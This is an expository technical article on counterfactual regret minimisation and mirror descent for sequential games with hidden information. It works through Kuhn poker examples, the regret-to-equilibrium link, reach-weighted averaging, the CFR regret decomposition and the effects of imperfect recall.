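# Counterfactual Regret Minimisation and Mirror Descent in Sequential Games, and How Regret Grows with the Payoff Range

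## Games with hidden information and the meaning of regret

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) and mirror descent are two methods for computing near-optimal strategies in games where players move in turn and some information stays hidden, with poker as the standard example. Both methods use self-play. A program holds a strategy for each player, plays the two against each other for many rounds, adjusts both after every round, and returns an average of the strategies it used. CFR splits the adjustment into one small problem for each situation a player can recognise, while mirror descent treats a player's whole strategy as one point in a geometric set and moves it in a single step.

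*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced CFR and used it to solve simplified versions of Texas hold'em poker with up to $10^{12}$ game states, about a hundred times more than earlier methods could handle. Mirror descent comes from convex optimisation and has better worst-case guarantees. However, Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* that it often performs worse than CFR on benchmark games. They add that mirror descent needs a step size suited to the size of the payoffs, while the update rules inside most versions of CFR need no such tuning. The guarantees for both methods also depend on the payoff range, Δ, and a wider range increases the number of rounds the theorems require.

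### The game as a tree

An extensive-form game is a tree of positions. Play starts at the root, and at each position one player, or chance, picks a branch. Play ends at a leaf $z$, where player $i$ receives the payoff $u_i(z)$. Chance represents random events such as the dealing of cards, and it picks its branches with fixed probabilities that all players know. In a two-player zero-sum game, $u_2(z) = -u_1(z)$ at every leaf.

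Information sets represent hidden information in a game. An information set of player $i$ is a group of positions at which $i$ moves and which $i$ cannot tell apart. All positions in the group must offer the same actions, since otherwise the player could tell them apart by their options. The player must also choose with the same probabilities at all of them.

Perfect recall is a further condition that rules out players who forget. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (Burch, Moravcik and Schmid, 2018) defines it as the requirement that any two positions in the same information set must follow the same sequence of that player's own information sets and actions. Without this condition, even the best reply to a known opponent becomes complicated (Schmid, 2021, *Search in Imperfect Information Games*). Nearly all the theory of CFR assumes perfect recall.

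The payoff range of player $i$ is the largest payoff minus the smallest:

$$\Delta_i = \max_z u_i(z) - \min_z u_i(z).$$

In a zero-sum game both players have the same payoff range, so a single Δ is enough. Definitions of Δ vary slightly. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) defines it as the largest payoff to either player minus the smallest payoff to either player. If player 1's payoffs run from 0 to 1, player 2's run from −1 to 0, so this definition gives 2, while the formula above gives 1. The player-by-player formula has the advantage that Δ stays the same when a constant is added to all of one player's payoffs, which doesn't affect how to play.

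### Kuhn poker

The smallest interesting example is a poker game that Harold Kuhn solved by hand in 1950 in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*. Researchers, including Li and Huang (2026) in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, still test new algorithms on it.

Each player antes one unit and draws one card from a three-card pack of Jack, Queen and King. The third card stays unseen. Player 1 acts first, and each action is either a pass or a bet of one unit. Play ends after two passes in a row or two bets in a row (a bet and a call), and the higher card wins. Play also ends when a player passes in reply to a bet (a fold), and that player loses the ante. Each deal can be played in five ways.

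| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 again | Payoff to player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | | +1 with the higher card, −1 with the lower |
| pass | bet | fold | −1 |
| pass | bet | call | +2 with the higher card, −2 with the lower |
| bet | fold | | +1 |
| bet | call | | +2 with the higher card, −2 with the lower |

The payoffs run from −2 to +2, so Δ = 4. Each of the six possible deals can end in five ways, so the tree has thirty leaves. It also has 24 positions at which a player moves, and these fall into twelve information sets of two positions each. Player 1 has six, one for each of the three cards at the start and one for each card after passing and facing a bet. Player 2 also has six, one for each card after a pass and one for each card after a bet. For instance, when player 1 holds the Queen at the start, they cannot tell whether player 2 has the Jack or the King.

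A behaviour strategy gives the probability of each action at each of a player's information sets. In Kuhn poker that comes to six numbers per player. Player 2's optimal strategy is to always bet or call with the King, call a bet with the Queen one time in three, bluff with the Jack one time in three after a pass, and otherwise pass or fold. Player 1 has a family of optimal strategies, one for each probability γ of betting the King at the start. In each of them, player 1 bets the Jack with probability γ/3 and always passes the Queen at first. If player 1 passes and player 2 bets, player 1 folds the Jack, calls with the King, and calls with the Queen with probability γ/3 + 1/3. When both play optimally, player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand, which Kuhn attributed to being forced to take the initiative.

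### Reach probabilities

Write $\sigma = (\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$ for a pair of strategies. The probability of arriving at a position $h$, its reach probability $\pi^\sigma(h)$, is the product of the probabilities of all the choices on the path from the root to $h$. Sorting the factors by who makes the choice gives

$$\pi^\sigma(h) = \pi_i^\sigma(h)\,\pi_{-i}^\sigma(h),$$

where $\pi_i^\sigma(h)$ collects player $i$'s own choices and $\pi_{-i}^\sigma(h)$ those of chance and the opponent. The expected payoff is then $u_i(\sigma) = \sum_z \pi^\sigma(z)\,u_i(z)$.

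In the optimal strategies with γ = 0, player 1 always passes first. The probability that player 1 gets the Queen, player 2 gets the Jack, and the play runs pass, bet, call is 1/6 × 1 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/54. Player 1's factors multiply to 1 × 1/3 = 1/3, and those of the deal and player 2 multiply to 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/18. For each deal, weighting the payoffs by the probabilities of the plays gives player 1 an average of −1 with Jack against Queen, −1 with Jack against King, 2/3 with Queen against Jack, −4/3 with Queen against King, 4/3 with King against Jack and 1 with King against Queen. The mean of these six is −1/18, which is the value of the game to player 1.

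Under perfect recall, player $i$ makes the same choices on the way to every position in one of their information sets $I$. Player $i$'s own part $\pi_i^\sigma$ is therefore the same at each of these positions, so we can write it as $\pi_i^\sigma(I)$. The later proofs use this fact constantly. The other part generally differs from position to position.

### Regret

Suppose the two players play $T$ rounds and use the strategies $\sigma^1, \dots, \sigma^T$. Player $i$'s regret is the amount by which the best single fixed strategy would have beaten the strategies they actually used, against the same opponent play:

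$$R_i^T = \max_{\sigma_i'} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( u_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}^t) - u_i(\sigma^t) \Big).$$

Regret compares a player's results with those of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. This strategy, $\sigma_i'$, is chosen with knowledge of everything the opponents played, but it must stay the same in every round. Zinkevich and colleagues divide the total regret by $T$ and call the result average overall regret. Here $R_i^T$ means the cumulative total and $R_i^T/T$ the average.

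Each round adds at most Δ to the regret, because both payoffs in the bracket lie within the same range. A player who learns nothing can therefore have regret of order $\Delta T$. An algorithm minimises regret if $R_i^T/T$ goes to zero whatever the opponent does.

The first round of Kuhn poker illustrates the definition. Many algorithms, CFR included, start by choosing every action with equal probability. If both players do so, the showdown payoffs average to zero over the deals. Player 1 also loses 1 when they pass and then fold to a bet (probability 1/8) and gains 1 when player 2 folds to a bet (probability 1/4), so player 1 earns 1/8 on average. Against a player 2 who acts at random, a best reply is to bet with every card, which earns −1/2 with the Jack, 1/2 with the Queen and 3/2 with the King, or 1/2 on average. Player 1's regret after one round is therefore 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8. For player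 2, the best reply earns 5/12 and random play earns −1/8, so the regret is 13/24.

### From low regret to equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Let $b_1(\sigma_2)$ be the most that player 1 can earn on average against $\sigma_2$, and $b_2(\sigma_1)$ the most that player 2 can earn against $\sigma_1$. The duality gap measures the distance from equilibrium by adding up these two best-reply payoffs:

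$$\mathrm{Gap}(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) = b_1(\sigma_2) + b_2(\sigma_1).$$

In a zero-sum game, the players' current payoffs sum to zero, so the sum of their best-response payoffs equals the sum of what each could gain by changing strategy alone. This sum is never negative, since each player can keep the present strategy, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. It is at most the payoff range Δ, because it is the difference between two expected payoffs of player 1. Published exploitability figures use different definitions. Burch and colleagues call this sum the exploitability, whereas Schmid first divides it by the number of players, and Li and Huang halve it for games in tree form.

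The link between regret and equilibrium is old enough that the literature calls it a folk theorem. Let $\bar\sigma_1$ and $\bar\sigma_2$ be the players' average strategies over the $T$ rounds, in a sense that needs a careful definition. The property they must have is that playing the average earns the average,

$$u_1(\bar\sigma_1, \sigma_2') = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T u_1(\sigma_1^t, \sigma_2') \quad \text{for every } \sigma_2',$$

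and likewise for player 2. Then in a two-player zero-sum game

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\bar\sigma_1, \bar\sigma_2) = \frac{R_1^T + R_2^T}{T}.$$

The proof takes three lines. Adding the two regrets gives

$$R_1^T + R_2^T = \max_{\sigma_1'} \sum_{t} u_1(\sigma_1', \sigma_2^t) + \max_{\sigma_2'} \sum_t u_2(\sigma_1^t, \sigma_2') - \sum_t \big(u_1(\sigma^t) + u_2(\sigma^t)\big).$$

The last sum vanishes because the game is zero-sum. By the averaging property, the first sum equals $T\,u_1(\sigma_1', \bar\sigma_2)$ and the second equals $T\,u_2(\bar\sigma_1, \sigma_2')$, so the total is $T$ times the gap. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) uses the same argument for games in table form. In the single round of random Kuhn poker, the best replies earn 1/2 + 5/12 = 11/12, which matches the sum of the regrets, 3/8 + 13/24 = 11/12.

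Zinkevich and colleagues state a slightly weaker version, that average regrets below ε make the average strategies a 2ε-equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching. This follows because neither player's gain can exceed the sum of both gains. A player who uses $\bar\sigma_1$ also earns at least the value of the game minus the gap against any opponent.

A bound on regret thus becomes a bound on computing time. Suppose each player's average regret is at most $c\Delta/\sqrt{T}$ for some constant $c$, the typical form of the bounds for CFR and mirror descent. Then the gap is at most $2c\Delta/\sqrt{T}$, and $(2c\Delta/\varepsilon)^2$ rounds are enough for a gap of ε. Doubling Δ at a fixed ε quadruples that number, but changing the currency so that Δ and ε both grow tenfold leaves it the same. The number is large in games such as no-limit Texas hold'em, where a few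 leaves carry very large payoffs but the desired ε is small. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes a version in which players start each hand with 20,000 dollars and the forced opening bets are 50 and 100 dollars. Δ is therefore 40,000 dollars, while the difference between good and worse play is often a few dollars per hand.

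The theorem applies only to the average strategies, and the strategies of the latest round may keep cycling without converging. It also requires both players' regrets to be measured over the same pairs of strategies. Many fast solvers break this condition by updating the players in turn, so the sums of payoffs no longer cancel. Burch and colleagues reproduce a small example in which both players have zero regret while the gap stays at one half.

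In games with more than two players, or with payoffs that do not sum to zero, low regret for every player guarantees only an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. This means that if a referee draws one of the $T$ rounds at random and has everyone play their strategy from that round, no player can gain much on average by committing beforehand to a fixed strategy instead. The players' separate average strategies need not form a Nash equilibrium, and no player is guaranteed a minimum payoff against opponents who play differently.

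### Why the average needs weights

In a game with more than one move per player, it is wrong to average behaviour strategies by taking the plain mean of the probabilities from the $T$ rounds at each information set.

Suppose player 1 holds the Queen in Kuhn poker and plays a different strategy in each of two rounds. In round 1 they pass, then call if player 2 bets. In round 2 they bet immediately. The second strategy never passes, but it must still specify an action for facing a bet after a pass, and here that action is to fold. If player 2 holds the Jack, bets after a pass and folds to a bet, player 1 wins 2 in round 1 and 1 in round 2, an average of 1.5.

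Under the plain mean, player 1 opens with a bet half the time and, after passing, calls half the time. Against the same opponent this wins 1 with probability 1/2, wins 2 with probability 1/4 and loses 1 with probability 1/4, for an expected payoff of 0.75. That is half the earlier earnings, because the plain mean gives the fold, which player 1 never actually made, as much weight as the call.

The remedy is to weight each round by the probability that the player's own choices lead to the information set in question:

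$$\bar\sigma_i(I)(a) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^T \pi_i^{\sigma^t}(I)\,\sigma_i^t(I)(a)}{\sum_{t=1}^T \pi_i^{\sigma^t}(I)}.$$

In the example, the weights at the second information set are 1 and 0, so the average strategy always calls there. It bets immediately half the time, passes and then calls the other half, and earns 1.5.

Why does this work in general? Because of an invariant that holds from the top of the tree down: the own reach of every information set under $\bar\sigma_i$ is the plain mean of its own reaches under $\sigma_i^1, \dots, \sigma_i^T$. At a player's first information sets all these reaches are 1. If the claim holds at $I$, multiplying the formula by $\pi_i^{\bar\sigma}(I)$ gives

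$$\pi_i^{\bar\sigma}(I)\,\bar\sigma_i(I)(a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T \pi_i^{\sigma^t}(I)\,\sigma_i^t(I)(a),$$

and by perfect recall this product is exactly the own reach of whatever information set of player $i$ comes next after action $a$. The claim therefore passes down to the leaves. An expected payoff is linear in the player's own reach of the leaves, with chance and the opponent supplying the coefficients, and so the average strategy earns the average payoff against every opponent. Where the denominator is zero, any choice will do, since the average strategy never gets there. *Model-Free Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Partially Observable Markov Games with Perfect Recall* (2021) isolates the same condition on the averaged reaches as the step on which the folk theorem depends.

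The weights leave out the reach probabilities of chance and the opponent because the averaging property has to hold against every opposing strategy, including ones that nobody used in the $T$ rounds. Schmid calls plain averaging a common mistake and gives an example in which one strategy reaches a position with probability 0.64 and another reaches it with probability 0.04. The correct average reaches it with probability 0.34, whereas the plain mean of the local probabilities reaches it with probability 0.25. These numbers arise if reaching the position takes two successive moves, each of which has probability 0.8 under one strategy and 0.2 under the other.

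### Why not write the game as a table

None of this would be necessary if one could treat the game as a single large table. A pure strategy is a complete plan that names one action at every information set. With player 1's plans as rows, player 2's as columns, and expected payoffs as entries, the tree becomes a matrix game in which each player makes one choice. A mixed strategy is then a probability distribution over plans, strategies are averaged by averaging their probabilities, and any regret minimiser for matrix games applies.

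In Kuhn poker each player has six information sets with two actions each, and so $2^6 = 64$ plans. Some of player 1's plans differ only in situations that cannot arise under those plans. For each card, player 1 can bet, pass and then fold, or pass and then call, so Kuhn counted $3^3 = 27$ plans for player 1 and $4^3 = 64$ for player 2. He then removed the plans that no sensible player would use and solved the remaining table of eight rows and four columns.

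If the betting rules stay the same, the game tree grows roughly with the square of the number of distinct cards in the pack, while the number of plans grows exponentially.

| Cards in the pack | Leaves of the tree | Information sets per player | Plans of player 1 | Plans of player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 6 | 27 | 64 |
| 6 | 150 | 12 | 729 | 4,096 |
| 13 | 780 | 26 | 1,594,323 | 67,108,864 |
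| 52 | 13,260 | 104 | about $6.5 \times 10^{24}$ | about $2.0 \times 10^{31}$ |

A computer can go through a tree of 13,260 leaves in an instant, but no computer can store $10^{31}$ probabilities. The table is impractical because Hedge, a standard regret minimiser that gives each action a probability exponential in its past success, has to keep and update a number for every plan in each round. The number of rounds is not the obstacle, since Hedge's regret with $N$ actions is of order $\Delta\sqrt{T \log N}$, and the natural logarithm of $2.0 \times 10^{31}$ is only about 72. *Computation of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum extensive-form games* (Farina, 2023) mentions that in rare cases a mathematical shortcut lets one work on the exponentially large object without writing it out, but this does not work in general. Two-player limit Texas hold'em has about $3.19 \times 10^{14}$ information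 sets by the count of Zinkevich and colleagues. Even with only two actions at each, the number of pairs of complete plans would have more than ninety trillion digits.

Behaviour strategies avoid the explosion because they need only one probability per action at each information set. *Foundations of Extensive Form Games* (Sakos, 2025) sets out Kuhn's theorem that, under perfect recall, they can reproduce the outcome probabilities of any mixed strategy. In the table for Kuhn's poker game, player 1's optimal mixed strategies form a five-dimensional set with twelve corner points, while the equivalent behaviour strategies form the family with the single parameter γ.

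With a behaviour strategy, the expected payoff is not linear in the player's action probabilities. The probability that player 1 passes with the Queen and then calls is a product of two of their own probabilities, and longer games give longer products. Standard regret minimisers need linear payoffs. Mirror descent restores linearity by using these products as the variables, which is called the sequence form. CFR keeps the behaviour strategy and relies on the fact that the player's total regret is at most a sum of separate regrets, one for each information set.

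## Splitting total regret across information sets

A player receives a payoff only at a leaf of the game tree, and that payoff depends on moves made before and after the choice at any one information set. CFR therefore needs a rule that credits each action with its share of the final result, with the shares adding up to the player's payoff in the whole game.

### Counterfactual value and counterfactual regret

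Let $I$ be an information set of player $i$, and let $\pi^\sigma(h,z)$ be the probability that play goes from position $h$ to leaf $z$ when everyone follows $\sigma$. The counterfactual value of $I$ is

$$v_i(\sigma, I) = \sum_{h \in I} \pi_{-i}^\sigma(h) \sum_{z} \pi^\sigma(h,z)\,u_i(z).$$

This is the expected payoff from the hands that pass through $I$, computed as if player $i$ always made the choices that lead there while chance and the opponents played as usual. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues, 2012) uses this form. Zinkevich and colleagues divide by the total weight $\pi_{-i}^\sigma(I)$, which gives a conditional expectation, and then multiply by the same weight when they define regret, so the regrets are the same.

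Write $v_i(\sigma, I, a)$ for the value when player $i$ takes action $a$ at $I$ and follows $\sigma$ everywhere else. The counterfactual regret of $a$ in round $t$, written $r^t(I,a)$, is $v_i(\sigma^t, I, a)$ minus $v_i(\sigma^t, I)$. Adding it up over $T$ rounds gives the total

$$R^T(I,a) = \sum_{t=1}^T r^t(I,a).$$

The immediate counterfactual regret is the largest of the totals at $I$. It is called "immediate" because the comparison changes only the choice at $I$ and leaves the player's later choices as they were.

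Suppose both players in Kuhn poker choose uniformly at random, and player 2 holds the Queen and faces a bet. Player 1 has either the Jack or the King. Each deal has probability 1/6 and player 1 bets half the time, so each position has weight 1/12. Folding loses 1 in both positions, for a value of −1/6. Calling wins 2 against the Jack and loses 2 against the King, for a value of 0. Uniform play earns the mean of the two, −1/12, so the regret is −1/12 for folding and +1/12 for calling.

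### Which probabilities belong in the weight

The weight has to include the probabilities from chance and the opponents because some situations come up more often than others, and their frequency can change from round to round. Suppose player 2 is at the same information set, holding a Queen and facing a bet. In round 1 player 1 bets every King and no Jack, and in round 2 player 1 bets no King and one Jack in a hundred. Given the bet, calling earns 1 less than folding in round 1 and 3 more in round 2, so calling comes out ahead by 2 in the unweighted sum. But player 2 holds a Queen and faces a bet on one hand in 6 in round 1 and one hand in 600 in round 2. Weighted by these frequencies, the difference is −1/6 + 3/600 = −97/600, so folding would have earned more over the two rounds.

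The player's own reach is left out because a player may be avoiding an information set only because they play it badly. The set then has no effect on what they currently earn, but playing it better could earn them more. Suppose player 2 folds to every bet and bets after every pass. Player 1 always bets the King, and would fold it if they passed and met a bet. Betting wins 1 each time, but passing and then calling would win 2. Since player 1 holds the King on one hand in three, this mistake adds 1/3 to the total regret in every round.

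If the weight included player 1's own reach, all regrets at the later information set would be zero, because player 1 never reaches it. At the start, passing would look worse than betting, since it leads to a fold, so no local regret would be positive and player 1 would repeat the mistake forever. With counterfactual weights, the later set has weight 1/3, and calling there has a regret of 1/3 × (2 − (−1)) = +1 in each round. Once player 1 learns to call, passing at the start is worth 2/3 and betting 1/3, so the opening changes too.

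CFR's averaging formula uses the opposite weight, the player's own reach alone. A program that mixes up the two weights still runs, but CFR's guarantee no longer holds.

### The exact identity

Let $\sigma_i'$ be any fixed strategy of player $i$, and let

$$R^T(I,\sigma_i') = \sum_a \sigma_i'(I)(a)\,R^T(I,a)$$

be the local regret against the choice that $\sigma_i'$ makes at $I$. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \Big(u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i}^t) - u_i(\sigma^t)\Big) = \sum_{I} \pi_i^{\sigma'}(I)\, R^T(I,\sigma_i'),$$

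where the sum on the right runs over all information sets of player $i$. Each local regret counts in proportion to the probability that the fixed strategy plays to reach the set. The strategies that player $i$ actually used do not affect these weights.

The proof works up the tree, one round at a time, so drop the index $t$ for now. Let $C(I,a)$ contain the information sets at which player $i$ may move next after taking $a$ at $I$. Let $\ell(I,a)$ be the sum of $\pi_{-i}^\sigma(z)\,u_i(z)$ over the leaves that follow $a$ at $I$ without another move by player $i$. Then

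$$v_i(\sigma,I,a) = \ell(I,a) + \sum_{J \in C(I,a)} v_i(\sigma,J).$$

This holds because player $i$ makes no choice between $a$ and the arrival at $J$. The weight of a position in $J$ is therefore the weight of the position above it in $I$ times the probabilities of the chance and opponent moves in between. Under perfect recall, every position in $J$ is reached by playing $a$ at $I$, so $v_i(\sigma,J)$ includes nothing from elsewhere in the game. Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, define counterfactual value by a recursion of this kind.

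Now let $V(I) = v_i(\sigma,I)$, and let $V'(I)$ be the counterfactual value when player $i$ switches to $\sigma_i'$ at $I$ and at every later set. The recursion gives

$$V(I) = \sum_a \sigma_i(I)(a)\Big[\ell(I,a) + \sum_{J} V(J)\Big], \qquad V'(I) = \sum_a \sigma_i'(I)(a)\Big[\ell(I,a) + \sum_{J} V'(J)\Big],$$

with $J$ running over $C(I,a)$. Subtract the first from the second, and split $V'(J)$ into $V(J)$ and the difference $V'(J) - V(J)$:

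$$V'(I) - V(I) = \sum_a \sigma_i'(I)(a)\,r(I,a) + \sum_a \sigma_i'(I)(a) \sum_{J \in C(I,a)} \big(V'(J) - V(J)\big).$$

The gain from switching at $I$ and below is thus the local regret at $I$ plus the gains at its successors, each weighted by the probability that $\sigma_i'$ plays from $I$ to that successor. By induction, this gain equals the sum of the local regrets at and below $I$, each weighted by the probability that $\sigma_i'$ plays from $I$ to that set. If $I$ has no successors, only its local regret remains. Otherwise, assume the claim holds for each successor $J$. Multiplying the weights in the sum for $J$ by $\sigma_i'(I)(a)$, where $a$ is the action leading to $J$, gives the probabilities of playing from $I$, so the claim also holds for $I$.

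At the top of the tree, hands in which player $i$ never moves contribute equally to both payoffs and cancel. The rest of the difference is the sum of $V'(I) - V(I)$ over player $i$'s first information sets, which proves the identity for one round. The weight $\pi_i^{\sigma'}(I)$ is the same in every round, so when we sum over the rounds it factors out and multiplies the running total $R^T(I,\sigma_i')$. If the weights depended on $\sigma_i^t$ instead, they would change every round and a local learner could not simply add up its regrets.

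Bai, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, derive a closely related result from the top down. They use a different kind of mixed strategy, which follows $\sigma_i'$ for the player's first few moves and $\sigma_i^t$ after that. Moving the switching point back by one move changes the payoff by the weighted local regrets at that depth, and these changes telescope to the full payoff difference between $\sigma_i'$ and $\sigma_i^t$.

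Player 1's first round of uniform play in Kuhn poker gives the following local regrets. The regret for passing at the start is the negative of the value in the middle column.

| Player 1's card | Regret for betting at the start | Regret for the better reply to a bet after passing |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | +1/8 | +1/12 (fold) |
| Queen | +1/8 | +1/12 (call) |
| King | +1/8 | +1/4 (call) |

A fixed strategy that always bets never reaches the sets in the last column, so the identity gives a regret of 3 × 1/8 = 3/8, which matches the earlier direct calculation. A strategy that always passes and then makes the better reply to a bet reaches all six sets with probability 1, so its regret is −3/8 + 5/12 = 1/24. Computed directly, this strategy earns 1/6, which is 1/24 more than the 1/8 from uniform play.

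### The 2007 inequality and where it is loose

The identity concerns one fixed strategy, whereas regret concerns the best one. To get a bound that covers all of them, replace $R^T(I,\sigma_i')$ by the largest $R^T(I,a)$ at $I$, replace that by zero if it is negative, and replace the weight $\pi_i^{\sigma'}(I)$ by 1. Each step can only raise the right-hand side, so

$$R_i^T \le \sum_I \max\Big(0,\ \max_a R^T(I,a)\Big).$$

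Zinkevich and colleagues proved this theorem in 2007, with both sides divided by $T$. Their proof also works up the tree, but it uses inequalities from the start. They define a full counterfactual regret, which compares the player's results with the best choices at $I$ and at every set below it. They bound it by the immediate regret at $I$ plus the positive parts of the full regrets at the player's next sets. If player $i$ doesn't move first, they add an artificial information set with one action at the start of the game so that the induction ends at a single set.

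Their bound is loose in two places. They maximise the immediate regret at $I$ separately from the regret below it, although the action that maximises immediate regret may not lead to the information sets with large regrets. Then they add up the regrets at the next information sets after every action, although a player who bets cannot also collect the gains that follow a pass.

In the Kuhn poker table, player 1's positive local regrets sum to 3/8 + 5/12 = 19/24, more than twice the true regret of 9/24. With the King, for example, the bound adds 1/8 for betting to 1/4 for calling after a pass, but the best fixed strategy can gain only 1/8. The bound is exact for player 2, who acts once per hand. Player 2's own reach probability is therefore 1 at all six of their information sets under every strategy, and the local regrets add up to the true regret of 13/24.

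The gap can be far larger in deep trees. Suppose a player chooses between two actions ten times in a row, and learns nothing between choices but remembers them all. The player has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 information sets, but a deterministic strategy reaches only ten of them. If the largest regret at every set is 1, the 2007 inequality gives a bound of 1,023, while the identity gives a bound of 10.

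Bai and colleagues prove an intermediate version. At each depth of the tree, they keep the weights and take the fixed strategy that maximises the weighted sum of immediate regrets, then add these maxima across depths. This gives 10 in the ten-choice example. In Kuhn poker it still gives 19/24, because one strategy (always bet) maximises the first depth and another (always pass) the second. They point out that this sharper form is already implicit in the 2007 proof. It helps them prove that the number of games needed to learn an equilibrium from play grows linearly with the number of information sets, where the best earlier bound grew quadratically.

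Small local regrets at every information set imply a small total regret, but the converse does not hold, because the best fixed strategy may never reach the information sets where local regret is large.

### What the identity assumes

The proof does not restrict the opponents. They may play badly, change their strategies at random, or choose them after seeing what player $i$ is about to do. There may be several opponents, and the payoffs need not sum to zero. Only player $i$ needs perfect recall, because the proof represents the opponents as a set of probabilities.

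The proof also makes no assumption about how player $i$ picks the local strategies. Zhang and colleagues note that CFR is sound with any no-regret algorithm at the information sets, although regret matching and its variants are by far the most effective in practice. They use the weights in their convergence proof, which covers games where some equilibrium strategy reaches every information set, so that no weight is zero.

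This freedom is limited because the local learners change each other's payoffs. Suppose player 2 keeps playing uniformly and player 1 has the King. In the first round, opening with a pass is worth 1/4 and opening with a bet is worth 1/2. Once player 1 learns to call when player 2 bets after the pass, passing is also worth 1/2, even though player 2's strategy hasn't changed. A learner that relies on stable payoffs could fail even against a stationary opponent, so each local learner needs a regret bound that holds for any sequence of payoffs.

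Within a round, however, the values $v_i(\sigma^t,I,a)$ do not depend on the probabilities chosen at $I$, because under perfect recall, play that has passed through $I$ never returns to it. The local learner therefore faces an ordinary repeated decision in which each action's payoff is fixed within each round.

### When players forget

The identity depends on perfect recall, which designers of poker programs break on purpose to save memory. CFR stores a number for every action at every information set, so they merge sets that differ only in old, unimportant information. If a merged set contains positions that the player reached by different choices of their own, $\pi_i^{\sigma'}(I)$ no longer has a single value, and the recursion can no longer assign the set to one place in the player's own tree. The learner at the merged set still achieves low local regret, but the local regrets need not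 bound the total regret.

A general fix is unlikely, because deciding whether a player can guarantee a given payoff in such games is NP-complete. Lanctot and colleagues instead looked for games where forgetting does little or no harm. Their running example is a poker game in which each player rolls one private die before each of two betting rounds, and the larger sum wins. In the forgetful version, a player in the second round remembers the bets and the sum of the dice, but not the separate rolls, so a 1 followed by a 5 looks the same as a 4 followed by a 2. This cuts the number of information set-action pairs from 2,610 to 860.

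Forgetting is harmless here because the merged situations are copies of each other. Lanctot and colleagues call a game well-formed if one can match up the leaves below any two merged sets so that four conditions hold:

- The payoffs of matched leaves are proportional.
- Their chance probabilities are proportional.
- The opponents see the same things and make the same moves on the way to both leaves.
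- From the merged set onwards, so does the player who forgot.

Under these conditions the positive regrets at the original sets are proportional to each other, and one shared strategy can serve them all. If CFR runs on the smaller game with regret matching, a player's total regret in the full game satisfies

$$R_i^T \le \Delta_i K \sqrt{|A_i|\,T},$$

where $|A_i|$ is the largest number of actions at any of the player's sets. The constant $K$ adds up, over the merged sets, the largest product of the two proportionality factors. For the dice game all factors are 1, so $K$ is simply the number of information sets the player has after merging.

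Lanctot and colleagues then relax the first condition and allow payoffs to differ from exact proportionality by up to a fixed amount. The bound on the average regret gains a term that grows with this amount and does not shrink with $T$, so the theorem no longer guarantees convergence. In an altered dice game, where player 1 wins a bonus from player 2 at a showdown if player 1's second roll is even, the measured regret rose with the size of the bonus but stayed far below the bound.

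Counterfactual regret minimisation can fail when the third condition is broken, and the same paper gives a small game in which it does. Chance picks one of four branches with equal probability, and player 1 learns only which of two pairs the branch belongs to. Player 1 can pass for a payoff of 0 or continue. If player 1 continues, player 2, who sees everything, can end the game, gaining an amount $\xi$ between 0 and 1 in one branch of each pair and losing $\xi$ in the other. If player 2 lets play go on, player 1 must choose left or right, but has now forgotten which pair the branch was in. Player 1 wins 1 by choosing right in one pair or left in the other, and loses 1 otherwise.

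CFR gets stuck on this game from the third round on. Player 2 ends the game in the two branches where doing so benefits it and continues in the others. At the last information set the two pairs have equal weight, so left and right both have a value of 0 and their regrets stay at zero. Player 1 therefore picks between them with equal probability, which means that continuing only exposes it to the loss of $\xi$, so it always passes and earns nothing. The fixed strategy that continues in just one pair and then picks the winning side would earn $(1-\xi)/4$ per round, so total regret grows without limit even though every local regret stays bounded. With perfect recall, the last set would split in two, each half would have a clear best action, and CFR would no longer get stuck.

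Many practical cases lie between these extremes. In phantom tic-tac-toe, where players cannot see each other's marks, Lanctot and colleagues let players forget the order of their successful moves, which saved 87 per cent of the memory, but the average regret no longer tended to zero. In the dice-bidding game Bluff, remembering only the last eight bids saved 85 per cent of the memory and increased regret very slightly after millions of iterations. Neither version is well-formed, so the theorems do not explain why forgetting did so little harm.

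### Beyond game trees

The decomposition depends less on games than on the structure of the player's strategy set. *Regret Circuits* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2019) develops this idea, giving rules for building a regret minimiser for a complicated convex set from regret minimisers for simpler ones. Payoffs must be linear in the point the learner chooses.

Two rules are enough to recover CFR. If the set is a product, meaning that the learner picks one point from each of several sets, then the regrets add. The other rule covers mixtures of points from sets $X_1,\dots,X_n$. In each round, one learner per set picks a point $x_k^t$, and an extra learner picks mixing weights $\lambda_k^t$. Let $u^t$ be the payoff vector. The extra learner receives $\langle u^t, x_k^t\rangle$ as its payoff for option $k$. Against a fixed mixture with weights $\lambda_k^*$ and points $x_k^*$, the regret is

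$$\sum_t \sum_k (\lambda_k^* - \lambda_k^t)\,\langle u^t, x_k^t\rangle \;+\; \sum_k \lambda_k^* \sum_t \langle u^t, x_k^* - x_k^t\rangle.$$

When an extra learner chooses how to mix strategies from several sets, the total regret is that learner's regret plus a weighted sum of the regrets of the learners for each set. The weights come from the fixed mixture that regret is measured against. At an information set, the extra learner chooses the action probabilities, and each action's subtree supplies one of the sets. Below one action, the player needs a plan for every situation that might come next, so the set of plans is a product of the sets for those situations. Alternating the mixture and product rules up the tree gives the CFR identity again. The calculus also handles constraints that tie several information sets together, such as a limit on how often a player may bet over all their hands,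 which ordinary CFR cannot enforce.

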